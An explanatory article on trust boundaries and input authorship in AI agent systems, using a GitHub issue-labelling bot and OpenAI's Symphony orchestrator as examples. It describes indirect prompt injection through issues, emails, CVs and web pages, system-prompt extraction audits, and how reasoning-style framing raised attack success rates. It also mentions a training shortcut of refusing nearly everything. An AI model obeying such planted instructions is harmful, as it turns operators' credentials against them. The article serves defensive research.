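# Trust boundaries and input authorship in AI agent systems

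## What are trust boundaries and input authorship in an agent system?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The field has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, uses a similar working one: a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. People other than the one running an agent write much of the text it acts on. Input authorship is the question of who wrote, edited or caused each piece of that text. A trust boundary is a line in the system where text or requests need checking before anything relies on them. The two ideas are related because the people who can write what an agent reads often have no right to direct it.

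Suppose a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, lets anyone with an account report a bug by opening an issue, a public page with a title, a description and comments. The project's maintainers, the people who run it, have set up a bot that reads each new issue and attaches a label such as "crash", "documentation" or "security". The bot is a language model with two tools, one that searches old issues and one that changes labels.

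### How several authors end up in one text

An agent run starts with a trigger, which in this example is someone opening an issue about a crash. In other systems it could be a mention of the agent's name or a timer. The harness, the program around the model that manages its prompts and tools, then assembles the text the model will work from. It starts with the operator's prompt, which here contains the maintainers' standing instructions about which labels exist and when each applies. Next is the request for this run. In a chat product a user would type it, but here it is a fixed line telling the model to label the new issue. The issue itself comes last. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, such as a search for similar crashes. The harness runs the search, appends the results and sends the longer text back to the model, and this repeats until the model sets a label. The search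 results are old issues, so by this point half a dozen strangers may have written part of what the model is reading.

All of this input reaches the language model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that instructions and data share this sequence, and that the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A programmer can send a database the command and the customer's input separately, and the database engine will never run the input as a command. A language model has no separate place for data and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark the parts and train a model to weigh them differently, but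 David C regards every such effort as adding a distinction to a technology that does not have one.

### Principals and outside authors

A principal is anyone whose instructions the agent should follow. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, adds that the agent acts on a principal's behalf. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. The other side in a negotiation, for example, is not a principal, though Claude should still be honest with them.

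The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent and supplies its credentials (the keys or tokens that let it act). A user makes requests of the agent within limits the operator sets. One person can be both, such as a developer who builds an app and uses it alone. Anthropic defines these parties by their role in the conversation, regardless of what kind of entity they are. The companies that make the models also count themselves as a source of instructions. OpenAI, for example, lists itself, developers and users, and notes that their instructions can conflict.

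An outside author can write text the agent reads but has no right to direct the agent. Nearly everyone on the bug tracker is an outside author. Outside authors can be hard to tell from users, because both type a message and the bot responds. The difference is what the operator has allowed them to do. If the maintainers announce that reporters may ask the bot to relabel their own issues, reporters become users for that one purpose and stay outside authors for everything else.

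Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions that don't come from its principals as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them but base its actions on what the user wants. The same applies between agents. An orchestrator, which may itself be a Claude model, is the program that picks up tasks, starts agents on them and tracks their progress. It acts as operator or user toward those agents, and what they send back counts as information. This describes Anthropic's aims and doesn't show that the models meet them.

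The account name on an issue may not identify who wrote all of its text, because many projects supply a template that puts the maintainers' words into every new issue. In their census of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo compared each item with the project's templates. Without that check, they would have attributed 60% of the passages their classifiers confirmed to the wrong author. The record of where a piece of text came from and who changed it is called its provenance. GitHub keeps some of this record, such as the account and the time, but the model can't use it if the harness passes on only the text.

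The wording of a sentence does not settle whether it is an attack. Suppose a sentence tells the bot to leave the "security" label off any report about the login page. In the maintainers' prompt, this is configuration, perhaps because another team handles login bugs. In a stranger's bug report, the same sentence is an attack, since it would hide a hole in the login page from whoever watches that label. A scanner that checks only the sentence cannot tell the two cases apart. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by its victim, counting hidden text as an attack if it aims to turn somebody else's agent against the people it works for. Under this definition, the attacker can be a project's owner as well as a stranger.

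### Writing, starting and authorising

People tend to group three different rights under "access" to an agent: writing text it reads, starting a run, and authorising an action, which means deciding that a given party may cause it.

In the example project, a stranger who opens an issue both writes text and starts a run. If the bot runs only on new issues, a stranger who comments on an old one writes text without starting a run, and the bot doesn't see the comment until a later search returns it. A nightly timer would start runs without writing any text. Neither the strangers nor the timer can authorise anything. Only the maintainers can decide that the bot may remove a "security" label from an issue, and they probably decided this once, in advance and for every case, when they gave the bot its credentials.

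Real applications split the rights in similar ways. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the security tests in *GreyZone* on open-source agents developed for actual use. One of them, kubectl-ai, operates clusters of machines. It has to read a cluster's event messages to work out what has gone wrong, but it must not take anything in them as permission to change who has access. Another, Clawith, is an assistant for companies. An ordinary member of a group chat can ask it questions, but has no right to client information that an administrator gave it in private, even if the member asks for it outright. Zhou and colleagues' general rule is that access to a resource or tool must stay subject to the application's permissions and the requester's authority. Under this rule, the labelling bot has at least two trust boundaries, one where a public issue enters its context and one where its output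 changes a label.

An early case shows what happens when nobody keeps the rights apart. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work with text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, so anyone on Twitter could start the bot and write its input. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) recounts how strangers got it to disclose its instructions and to post a threat against the president. The startup had authorised neither, but whatever the model wrote went out under the startup's name. An agent's trust domain is the set of people and programs that can in practice steer it, whether or not anyone meant them to. Although a single company operated this bot, its trust domain included everyone on Twitter. Working out how far a trust domain reaches requires finding out who can edit each thing the agent reads.

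It also matters whose agent reads a text, because that determines whose credentials an attacker could misuse. Nakibly and Babo compare READMEs and issues on GitHub. A README is the page that introduces a project. Maintainers write it, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a programmer asks a coding assistant to build someone else's library into a program. An attack in a README therefore targets visitors and requires a maintainer willing to attack their own project's users. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it to sort reports, review code, or run commands in the project's automated tests. These agents often have access to a token that can change the repository, a command line, or the secrets of the workflow they run in, and opening an issue can be enough to start one. Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in issues.

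Whether someone is trusted thus depends on the agent. A maintainer is a principal for the project's bot but an outside author for every visitor's assistant.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow instructions that the text's author had no right to give. Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Programmers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction and a customer's text into one string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, a database attack that exploits the same kind of joining, and hoped for the same fix, an interface that takes instructions and data separately. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

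In Goodside's examples the attacker is the user. This is direct injection, where a user who has a right to make requests exceeds the limits the operator set. Until early 2023 most discussion assumed that attacks took this form. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that once an application fetches web pages or reads email, someone with no access to the application can steer it by writing text that it will later retrieve, making the user the victim. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page the user had open. An attacker needed only the ability to publish a web page, because instructions on the open page affected the model even when the user could not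 see them.

Greshake and colleagues grouped attacks by how the attacker's text reaches the system. An attacker can plant the text on a website or in a code repository and wait for the system to retrieve it, or send it by email. An attacker can also trick a user into copying the text from a website and pasting it into the chat, so the system can't assume that users wrote everything they submit.

They likened processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison is strongest when the model has tools. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an unknown sender's message carries hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent follows them by gathering sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the sender. The sender could only email the recipient, as anyone with the address can, but the agent could read the inbox and send messages from it.

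An agent's operator can seldom stop outsiders from writing text that the agent reads. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter can hardly stop candidates from writing their own CVs, and a public bug tracker needs to accept reports from the public to be useful.

### The confused deputy

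Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

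The compiler, not the user, wrote to the billing file, using a permission it had been given for something else. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff granted the extra permission. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate powers and mistakenly uses them for someone who lacks them. The labelling bot is in the same position. Its token comes from the maintainers, but some of the text it reads comes from strangers. When it changes a label, GitHub checks the token but not who wrote the text that led to the change.

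Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. A request to write the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy became convinced that capabilities were the answer. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user hands over another for the debugging output. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such capability to hand over, and knowing the file's name is no longer enough to gain access.

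It is debatable how much of this applies to agents. David C thinks the confused deputy is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection is, but with a large reservation. He says engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make an attack less likely or less damaging. Hardy's example at least partly supports this. The compiler trusted the user for only one thing, a file name, and Tymshare could change how the compiler handled it. With a model, any sentence in the context may affect how it uses any of its tools. Even if the labelling bot has a separate capability for each label, a stranger's bug report can still influence which one it uses. But no report can get the bot to delete code if it has no capability to do so.

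## Can a model tell whose instructions it is reading?

The labelling bot would be much safer if its model could tell the maintainers' sentences from a stranger's and obey only the maintainers. Developers try to achieve this by labelling each part of the input with its source and then training the model to give some labels priority over others.

### Message roles and delimiters

The earliest language models continued whatever text they received. A model given a question might respond with another question (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). People got answers by formatting the input like a play script, with a speaker's name before each turn. Developers later replaced the names with tags that software inserts and users do not control.

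A harness now sends the model a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever builds the application. User messages contain what people type, assistant messages contain the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain what programs return, such as search results. In the labelling bot, the maintainers' standing instructions would go in a developer message, the fixed request in a user message, and old issues found by the search in tool messages. The role tags are tokens in the single sequence that the model reads.

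Inside a message, a developer can also set off a document with delimiters, such as a line of symbols before and after it, and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An outsider who guesses the delimiter can write it too, so some developers use a random string. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tried both methods on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model. On one set of attacks, ordinary delimiters cut the success rate from 32.5% to 11.7%. On a second set, they cut it only from 24.1% to 22.4%, while random strings cut it to 12.1%. On a third set, built from maths problems, random strings raised the success rate from 17.2% to 26.6%.

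### The chain of command

Labeling the source of each input is of little use unless the model knows which source to follow when two disagree. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, trace the formal version of this idea to Wallace and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that models often gave the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) the same priority as text from users and third parties. Wallace and colleagues defined an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved content, and showed that training a model on it improved robustness.

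OpenAI calls its current version the chain of command, which has five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool messages, earlier assistant messages, quoted text, images and anything marked as untrusted have no authority.

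The model should first collect the candidate instructions, which are those in the Model Spec plus any in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake, and follow the rest.

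Text in a tool result or a quoted document has no authority to instruct the model unless an instruction with authority delegates some to it. Such delegation is common in agent work and hard to limit, so the model has to judge how far it extends. A programmer who tells an agent to follow the steps in an installation guide has delegated authority to whoever wrote the guide. A maintainer who says "fix the bug described in this issue" has delegated some to the stranger who wrote the issue, but presumably not the right to have the agent publish the project's passwords.

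Under Anthropic's constitution, instructions in a tool result or document are also only information, because they don't come from a principal. OpenAI ties authority more closely to the format of the input, since an instruction's authority level depends on the role of the message it is in. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes they name, such as how models should relate to teenagers, don't concern instruction authority.

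OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler formula than the Model Spec. It ranks sources in the order system, developer, user, tool, and has the model follow a lower source only where it does not conflict with a higher one. Tool text therefore ranks last but still has some authority, whereas the Model Spec gives it none. Suppose a bug report asks the bot to search for an unrelated word. The maintainers never mentioned that word, so the request does not conflict with their instructions. A model that merely ranked tool text last could comply, while a model that followed the Model Spec would not.

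### Training on conflicts between sources

Neither formula has any effect until developers train the model to follow it, and OpenAI states in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully comply. Developers usually use reinforcement learning: they generate conversations in which two sources conflict, let the model respond, and reward it when it obeys the source with more authority.

OpenAI found three problems with the simple form of this method. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even if it has ranked the sources correctly. Conflicts can be matters of opinion, and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. The model being trained may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing nearly everything, that earns rewards but makes it useless.

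Its training set, IH-Challenge, uses very simple tasks to avoid these problems. A higher-role message might tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-role message then tries to get it to answer differently. A short Python script checks whether the response followed the higher-role instruction, so no judge is needed. OpenAI also included tasks that penalise the obvious shortcuts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on this set. On TensorTrust, a benchmark drawn from a game about extracting a protected secret, the model's score for resisting users who tried to override the developer rose from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenAI's own test of conflicts between developer and user, it rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The score for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Scores on science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat fell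 from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The trained model also resisted more injections in tool output on two benchmarks, one academic and one internal. This is the best evidence for the method, because the training tasks were much simpler than those attacks. However, the internal benchmark used a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the new training.

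This kind of training makes rewarded responses more likely. The model learns a tendency to treat text according to its label, and that tendency can be weaker on inputs that differ from the training examples. Training does not add a check that every instruction must pass, like the one an operating system runs to see whether a user may open a file.

### Why a role label is weak evidence of authorship

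Role labels record where the application put a piece of text, so even a model that respected them perfectly could not use them to tell who wrote it. In the Model Spec, the user role covers what people type but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never produced.

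Suppose the labelling bot's harness pastes the new issue straight after the fixed request, in the same user message. Under the chain of command, unquoted instructions in that message have user authority, so a model that followed OpenAI's rules exactly would obey the stranger who wrote the issue. The maintainers can prevent this by quoting the issue or marking it as untrusted, but the model cannot do it for them. A principal's comment can also lose its authority. If a search returns a maintainer's comment among twenty from strangers, the whole result has no authority, even though the maintainer is a principal.

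The label may also have little effect inside the model. Ye and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role the model's internal activations represent. A probe trained on ordinary chats would learn that questions usually come from users. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues used passages of web text, each wrapped in the tags of five roles in turn. Only the tags varied, so the probe could learn only how tags affect the activations.

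They then moved the users' messages from 200 real conversations into tool tags, which resembles what happens when a web page contains a request. On four open models, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role no more than 20%, so the models mostly treated text that sounded like a user as user text, despite the tool tags. For system text, position mattered more than tags. The probe's estimated probability of the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and adding real system tags further down made no difference.

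This confusion predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a secret file to an outside server while it summarised a web page, changing only the text around the command. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe's estimate for the user role was lowest, and 70% of the time where it was highest. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger commercial models may represent roles more cleanly. Still, the result gives a plausible reason why labels fail, which is that the model infers the role partly from the style of the text, and an outside author controls that style even though the application controls the tag.

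### Marking every token with its origin

Zhang and colleagues changed the model itself so that the style of a text would no longer interfere with the label marking its origin. In their design, the application assigns every token to one of four rings. Ring 0 holds the operator's instructions, Ring 1 the model's own output, Ring 2 the user's input and anything else the application trusts, and Ring 3 untrusted outside content.

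The ring enters the calculation in two places. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the first change adds a learned list for the token's ring, multiplied by a learned factor that keeps it from fading in later steps. The second change affects attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the one the model is processing. Normally the attention score between two tokens depends on their content. Zhang and colleagues added a term that depends only on their rings:

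score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here q and k are vectors the model computes from the two tokens, d is their length, and r is each token's ring. B is a table of sixteen learned numbers. Before the second stage of training, two of them are strongly negative and the rest are zero. One of the two reduces attention from the model's own output to Ring 3. The other reduces attention from the user's text to Ring 3, since information from an outside instruction could otherwise reach the output through the user's tokens. The model converts scores to weights by exponentiation, so a value of −5 would shrink a token's weight by a factor of about 150 relative to the others. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the value they used.

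They added these parts to existing models and trained them in two stages. The first stage used 105,000 ordinary examples to restore general ability. The second used 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of them containing an injection, to teach the model to ignore Ring 3. For comparison, they also fine-tuned unmodified models without the rings. The results for LLaMA-3-8B are below. The first test resembles the training data, and the others come from other sources.

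| Attack success rate | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.50% | 21.30% | 24.14% | 17.22% |
| Fine-tuning without rings | 0.80% | 2.32% | 8.62% | 0.33% |
| Fine-tuning with rings | 0.69% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning alone did nearly as well on attacks similar to those in the training data. The rings helped more against unfamiliar attacks, and on another model, Mistral-7B, they cut the success rate of PI-Attack from 17.77% to 0.03%. The attention term provides most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in the trained LLaMA model, attacks succeeded 68–90% of the time, far more often than with no defence.

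They also tested attackers who had full access to the model's weights and could optimise their text against it. One method's success rate fell from 50.71% without a defence to 1.44%. Another's fell from 48.44% to 1.56% according to the results table, though the text gives 0.87%. In this design, the attacker's wording cannot change a token's ring.

The drawback is that the model loses the data in Ring 3 along with the instructions. If the labelling bot's harness put a bug report in Ring 3, the bot could hardly read the report it had to label. If it put the report in Ring 2, the stranger's instructions would get through as trusted text. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the injection data they built by putting the useful context in Ring 2 and only the inserted attack in Ring 3. They could do this because the labels already separated the attack from the document. A real application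 can trace a sentence to the email it came from, but it can't identify which sentence in the email is hostile.

Zhang and colleagues tested general usefulness on 805 open-ended requests, so they did not measure performance on work that depends on untrusted documents. They acknowledge that such work needs finer rings, or milder suppression combined with a detector. None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. The design looks strong for text an agent can ignore, but agents mostly fetch text because they need it.

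### Tracing an action back to an instruction

An agent that needs outside text could instead read everything and have its actions checked afterwards. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, which looks for the part of the input that led to a proposed tool call. It then checks whether that part's source had enough authority for the call.

AttnLocate takes the attention weights from when the model produces the call. It averages them within each layer and then combines the layers, counting those about two-thirds of the way through the model most heavily. A small neural network, of a type first used to pick out regions in images, searches the result for a stretch of outside text that acted as an instruction. If it finds one, AttnLocate looks up who supplied the text and compares that party's authority with the minimum the operator has set for the action.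 An operator might require little authority to change a label from "crash" to "documentation" but a maintainer's authority to remove a "security" label. A suspicious sentence that did not influence the call does not trigger an alarm.

Gao and colleagues tested ten agent configurations built on open models, with attacks hidden in tool descriptions and tool results. On average, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. At those rates, most alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls followed an outsider's instruction, AttnLocate would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 66 of the 990 legitimate calls, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

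The share of attacks caught fell from 97% for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 86% for those above 2,048, and working agents routinely read far more than that. AttnLocate also needs the model's attention weights, which are available to an operator who runs an open model but usually not to one who rents a model through a company's interface. The 93.4% applies only to attacks that were not written to evade the detector, because Gao and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about it.

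### How well current models hold out

The broadest recent test covers a simpler case, in which a user tries to override the system prompt directly. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took 363 models from the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They put a random 16-character code in each system prompt, along with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code.

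The agent got the code at least once from 296 of the 363 models. Its first technique, which took a single message, worked on 116 of them. Another 17 models couldn't be tested, some because they produced only audio. The remaining 50 never revealed the code, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. In a late phase aimed mainly at the models that remained, the attackers held about 2,700 more conversations and obtained only one more code.

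The newest models from the large companies resist attacks much better than most, but progress has not been steady. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all revealed it. The audit cannot show how often a given model fails, because the attackers stopped testing each model once they had succeeded. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also stress that a model that kept the code secret has only withstood the techniques they tried. They did not test instructions hidden in documents, which are the labelling bot's main problem.

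The success rate of hidden instructions depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts. Ye and colleagues tested several OpenAI models from 2025 with a web page that told the agent to upload a secret file. With an ordinary planted command, the attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on all of them. In a related test on harmful chat requests, they kept the argument in the added text but removed the reasoning style, and average success fell from 61% to 10%.

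Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others that found the same gap on a larger scale. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. Benchmark designers usually choose their attacks before they see the defence, whereas a real attacker can choose afterwards.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

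Even a fixed attack can succeed if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63.4%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%. On a public bug tracker, an attacker may only need to open an issue to make each attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. If one bot in 100 always obeys a certain planted instruction and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts against one randomly chosen bot still have only a 1% chance of success. Such fixed differences between targets can only lower the figure below 63.4%. An operator who notices the first few failures and blocks the account can also lower it.

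An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often. In Ye and colleagues' 1,000 attempts, the success rate of a fixed command ranged from 2% to 70% depending on the text around it. If an attacker found a version that worked 70% of the time, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of two independent tries would succeed. The attacker may also be able to practise in private, because many projects publish their bots' configuration and anyone can rent the same model. The maintainers would then see only the version that works. A success rate per attempt therefore means little without knowing how many attempts were allowed and what the attacker could learn from each.

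### Can training solve the problem?

OpenAI argues for training because it generalises. A model trained only on simple conflicts got better at resisting realistic injections, and OpenAI expects such training to become more important as agents gain autonomy. The fifty models that kept their codes in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' audit are consistent with this. If the trend continues, the remaining failures might become rare enough for operators to handle like other software faults.

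David C's view that language models are inherently confusable implies that training can't eliminate every failure. Ye and colleagues agree that current defences don't address the cause, but they are less pessimistic in principle. They think today's models have mostly memorised what attacks look like. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will miss other kinds of attack and be less likely to comply when its own user wants a file uploaded. They argue that a model that correctly perceived who was speaking would avoid both problems, but they leave open how to train or design one.

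Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. If training on conflicting instructions teaches a model who is speaking, Ye and colleagues' probes should show the tags gaining influence relative to style as training proceeds. If the probes show no change while benchmark scores rise, the model has probably learned to recognise attacks instead. OpenAI's published results cover only behaviour and don't distinguish between these two explanations.

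For an operator deciding what to build now, the evidence favours David C.'s view. Training has made the best models harder to attack, which is useful, but a low failure rate on known attacks doesn't put an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve, and a security boundary needs such a limit. Better training also wouldn't fix the harness's mistakes, such as pasting a stranger's report into a user message. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A 1% failure rate would be acceptable for the labelling bot if the bot could only swap "crash" for "documentation", because a maintainer can swap the label back, but not for an agent that can publish code to thousands of users. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce critical behaviour outside the model, with checks that do not depend on its judgement.

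## How does a task board or queue come to command an agent?

The labelling bot reads strangers' issues, but its request is a fixed line that the maintainers wrote. Some newer systems instead take each task on a company's board as the request, so whoever writes the task tells the agent what to do.

A task board is a shared list of work. Each task, also called a ticket or an issue, has a title, a description and a state such as "Todo" or "Done". People usually see the states as columns and drag tasks from one to the next. Linear, Jira and GitLab offer such boards. On an ordinary board, a person reads a ticket before acting on it, and can ignore it or ask its writer what they meant. An orchestrator that starts agents directly from the board removes this human review.

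### Why OpenAI connected its board to agents

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, describe Symphony, an orchestrator they built at OpenAI. Their colleagues had been running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in interactive sessions, and most could manage three to five at once before switching between them became painful. Symphony instead assigns an agent to every open task, and people review the results. On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the project) rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This is OpenAI's own count, and it doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

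Symphony also widened the group of people who can start work, because an account on the board is enough to do so. The team's product manager and designer now file feature requests directly, without a copy of the code or a Codex session, and get back a review package that includes a video of the working feature. One engineer made three significant changes from the Linear app on his phone.

OpenAI released Symphony mainly as a written specification and doesn't plan to maintain it as a product. It encourages readers to have their own coding agents build a version. Other programmers have published variants, including one that runs Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub Issues, according to the news site The Decoder. Each builder has to decide whatever the specification leaves open.

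### From ticket to prompt

An operator gives Symphony a key to Linear, a project identifier, and a WORKFLOW.md file. The file is kept in the code repository and contains the settings and a prompt template with blanks for task details. The post prints part of the specification. A longer copy from June 2026, *Symphony Service Specification*, gives the following procedure and defaults.

1. Every 30 seconds, Symphony looks up the tasks that already have agents and stops any agent whose task has left the active states.
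2. It fetches the project's tasks in the active states, which are "Todo" and "In Progress" unless the operator changes them.
3. It sorts them by priority and then by age, skips any "Todo" task that an unfinished task is blocking, and starts agents until ten are running.
4. For each new agent, it creates a working directory, fills the blanks in the template with the task's fields, and starts Codex with the result.
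5. Each time the agent finishes a turn (one stretch of work), Symphony checks the task's state again. If the task is still active, it tells the agent to continue, up to 20 turns per session.

If a slot is free, a task that enters "Todo" gets an agent within about half a minute. A turn can last up to an hour, so one task can occupy an agent for up to 20 hours in a single session.

The task may also get more than one session. When a session ends normally, Symphony waits about a second and starts another if the task is still active. After a failure it waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. The published retry algorithm has no limit on the number of sessions, so an attacker may get several tries from one ticket. The tries stop when someone, usually the agent itself, moves the ticket to a state such as "Human Review".

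Symphony only reads the board. The agent posts comments and moves tickets, and an operator can give it a tool for this that sends requests to Linear with Symphony's key. Kotliarskyi and colleagues built the tool so that agents would never see the key and therefore couldn't leak it. But the tool accepts arbitrary requests, so a misled agent can still do anything the key permits. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, which let a user overwrite the billing records without holding the compiler's permission.

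Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, maintains a version of Symphony whose setup guide tells operators to use a personal Linear key. Linear attributes requests made with that key to the person who created it, so a ticket or comment the agent writes can appear under an employee's name.

### The missing author

Symphony converts each Linear task into a record with twelve fields:

- two identifiers
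- the title and description
- the priority and state
- a branch name and a web address
- the labels and any blocking tasks
- the times of creation and last update

No field records who created the task, who last edited it, or who is assigned to it. The longer *Symphony Service Specification* has the same twelve fields.

An operator can't fix this in the template alone. The specification requires a template to fail if it uses an unknown variable, so adding a variable for the author's name would produce an error instead of a run unless the team first added that field to the record. Linear stores who created a task, and an agent with the Linear tool could look it up, but only if its instructions told it to. The model would then be judging its own instructions.

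Automattic's *Symphony* includes a short sample template with a statement that the agent is working on a Linear issue, an instruction to follow the repository's conventions, and the issue's title and description. Symphony sends the completed template to Codex as one piece of text, in the place where a person using Codex directly would type a request. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the description therefore has the user's authority.

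The agent is supposed to do what the ticket asks, so the template is working as intended. But it also makes anyone who can write a ticket a principal. The template presents every ticket to the model in the same way, whether it was written by the head of engineering or by someone who should never have had an account. The board's access control therefore ends up determining who is a principal and who is an outside author.

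Adding an author field would be of limited help, because one person can create a ticket and another can rewrite it. The record's update time shows only that something changed. If a program created the ticket, the field would contain the program's name.

### What Symphony leaves to the operator

The specification doesn't require a particular sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach) or a particular rule for when a person must approve an action. Implementers choose and document their own. Symphony explicitly does not aim to be a multi-tenant control plane, meaning one service that several groups share while it keeps them apart.

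The specification gives an example of a high-trust configuration that approves every command and file change automatically and fails the run if the agent needs input from a person. With these settings, nobody intervenes between the ticket and the finished work.

According to the security chapter in the longer copy, running agents on issue trackers and other sources with outside content can lead to leaked data, destructive changes or a fully compromised machine. Implementers should not assume that tracker data is trustworthy just because it arrives through a normal workflow. The suggested precautions, all optional, include separate credentials, network restrictions, a Linear tool that works only within the intended project, and filters on which issues, teams or labels can reach an agent.

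The loose arrangement is easy to defend for OpenAI's own use. The people on the board are employees who already had the right to ask for software changes, and someone can discard a bad result. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that almost nothing is lost when an attempt goes wrong. That is true of the code, but not of what an agent does while it works, such as sending a file to an outside server or changing other tickets, because rejecting the pull request doesn't undo those actions.

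Two of the variants show how builders have filled the gap. Automattic describes its version as a preview for trusted environments that the operator controls, not a hardened multi-tenant service. It puts text about handling untrusted input at the start of every template and limits the agent's Linear updates to the current issue. An optional gate scores each issue for clarity before an agent starts, but it doesn't score who wrote the issue, so a well-written malicious ticket could easily pass.

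The other variant belongs to a single developer. Sepanski's *Security* lists malicious issue content first among its threats, ahead of a compromised tracker. The defences are good conventional engineering. A ticket's identifier may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so it can't point to a directory outside the workspace. Scripts receive the title as a variable, not as part of a command, and queries to Linear pass values separately from the query text. These measures stop a ticket from taking over the orchestrator through a malformed name or query. The description is the one field meant to carry instructions, and none of the measures limits what the model does after reading it.

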